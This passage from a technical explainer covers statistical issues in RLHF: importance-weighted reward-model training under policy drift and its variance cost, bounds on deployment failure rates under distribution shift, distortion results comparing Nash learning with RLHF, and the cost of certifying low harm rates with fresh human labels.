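w = π(y₁)π(y₂) / (π_ref(y₁)π_ref(y₂)),

which is how many times likelier the current policy π is to produce that pair of answers than the starting model π_ref. The weighted loss has the same expected value as the loss on new pairs from π, so the estimate is consistent again. Developers can calculate these weights exactly, because language models assign a probability to every answer.

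The cost is variance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted estimate's excess loss on the current policy's answers is at most

4W · R + W · C · √(2 ln(2/δ) / n).

W is the largest possible weight, C is the largest possible loss on one comparison, and R measures how well the class of reward models can fit random noise. R typically shrinks like 1/√n, so the number of comparisons must grow in proportion to W² to keep the bound constant. If each answer in a pair can become ten times as likely, W is 100 and the developer needs 10,000 times as many comparisons. In the RLHF run mentioned earlier, the ratio for a single answer averaged more than e²⁵.

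Ackermann and colleagues therefore flattened the weights in their language-model experiments by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. Weights this flat correct very little and give up the consistency that motivated the method, but the results still improved. In a summarisation test with one random seed, the win rate against reference summaries was 59.6% for ordinary training, 67.5% when they kept the original reward model and only changed the KL penalty to measure drift from a more recent policy, and 71.7% for the full method. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the change in the penalty.

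For new prompts, the developer also has to estimate the weights. Suppose 30 of 3,000 test prompts ask about medicines, the model fails on none of the 3,000, and medicines later make up 20% of use. With only 30 prompts on medicines, the failure rate on that topic could be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, so the 95% limit on the overall rate rises from 0.1% to 1.9%. Weighting can't correct for topics missing from the test, and even the 1.9% limit assumes that the developer knows the 20% figure and that later questions about medicines resemble those in the test.

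### Bounds for the worst case

A developer who doesn't know how conditions will change can use a bound that holds for a range of possible changes. Let p be an upper limit on the failure rate for prompts from the test distribution. If at most a share ε of prompts in deployment comes from outside that distribution, the failure rate in deployment is at most p + ε. If instead no prompt is more than W times as common in deployment as in the test distribution, the rate is at most Wp. With p = 0.1%, the limit is 5.1% for ε = 5% and 1% for W = 10.

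These bounds need no new data, but a developer can't get ε or W from test data. The first bound also can't certify a failure rate below ε, so to promise fewer than one failure in 1,000, the developer would have to argue that fewer than one prompt in 1,000 will be of a new kind.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply worst-case analysis to differences between people. They ask how far a method's average utility can fall below the best achievable one over every possible population of users. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and β is the reward difference that corresponds to a full unit of utility. If each user makes one comparison, then for every method there is a population on which the best achievable average utility is at least

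(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

times what the method achieves, even with unlimited users. At β = 5 this factor is 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best average utility.

Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, attains this limit. Standard RLHF can do worse. When a KL constraint keeps the policy near the starting model, its factor can grow exponentially in β, and for some ways of choosing pairs it is unbounded even when β is finite. The guarantee for Nash learning doesn't require knowing how users differ, but it is weak, and in the example with A and B, Nash learning would also select A.

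### Fresh human labels

The most direct remedy is to have people judge the current policy's answers to a random sample of current prompts. If a different person, drawn at random from a population, judges each answer, the judgments are independent, and the exact binomial limit applies to the rate at which people in that population call the answers harmful. This avoids errors from the learned cost model and from policy drift. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the corresponding result for preferences, that the share of randomly drawn annotators who prefer an answer is an unbiased estimate of the population's share.

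The main expense is paying people for their time. The students in the story study earned $100 each for 60 pairs and took about five minutes per pair. Certifying a failure rate of 0.1% requires 2,995 judgments, which at that rate would cost about $5,000 and take about 260 hours. Experts on dangerous topics would cost far more, and so would recruiting a new person for every judgment.

Annotators' mistakes become important when harm is rare. If annotators wrongly mark one in 1,000 harmless answers as harmful, a harmless model has only a 5% chance of receiving no such marks in 2,995 judgments. A second review of the marked answers can correct these mistakes, but it won't find harmful answers that the first annotator missed.

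Developers can also use fewer labels to correct the cost model's estimate. They compute the mean learned cost on a large sample of answers, then add the average difference between human judgments and learned costs on a random subset of that sample. The result is an unbiased estimate of the mean human judgment, however bad the cost model is, and its error depends mainly on how much the differences vary. The method saves labels only if the differences vary less than the human judgments do, which is hard to achieve when nearly every judgment is "harmless".

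Fresh labels describe the prompts and people at the time of collection, so the developer has to keep collecting them. They also don't change what a comparison measures. If 100,000 new people each compared A with B once, A would still win about 52.6% of the time.
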